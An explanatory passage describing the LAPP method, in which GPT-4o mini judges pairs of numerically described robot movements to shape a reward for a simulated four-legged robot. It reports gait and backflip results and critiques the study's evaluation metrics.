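Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, use a language model as the judge instead. A person describes the desired behaviour, for example a natural trotting gait. During training, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compares pairs of recorded movements and says which is better. It sees no video, only numbers such as body speed, height, tilt and which feet are touching the ground. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its output adds to a hand-written reward:

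reward = β × predicted preference + hand-written reward

The constant β is 1 for most tasks. The team regularly retrains the predictor on recent movements, so that the standard can change from standing up to walking well as the robot improves. In training the predictor, the team assumes that 15% of GPT-4o mini's answers are random, which limits the effect of any one wrong answer.

The instructions had a strong effect on a simulated four-legged robot. At a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second, it took 2.78 steps per second with the hand-written reward alone, 4.54 with a preference for quick steps and 1.67 with a preference for slow ones. With rewards from Eureka's method, the same preferences changed the rate only to 3.06 and 2.38. The robot also learned a full backflip, which neither the hand-written reward alone nor Eureka's method achieved. For this the team set β to 50, first taught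 the robot to jump, started some attempts in mid-air and made the robot lighter during training.

These results show that the robot followed instructions, but not that people found its movement natural. Jian and colleagues measured step rates and foot contacts and did not ask viewers to rate the gaits. For a bounding gait, in which the front feet land together and then the back feet, they calculated how often one foot of a pair touched the ground while the other did not. This error is zero for a perfect bound, but also for a robot that hops on all four feet at once or stands still.
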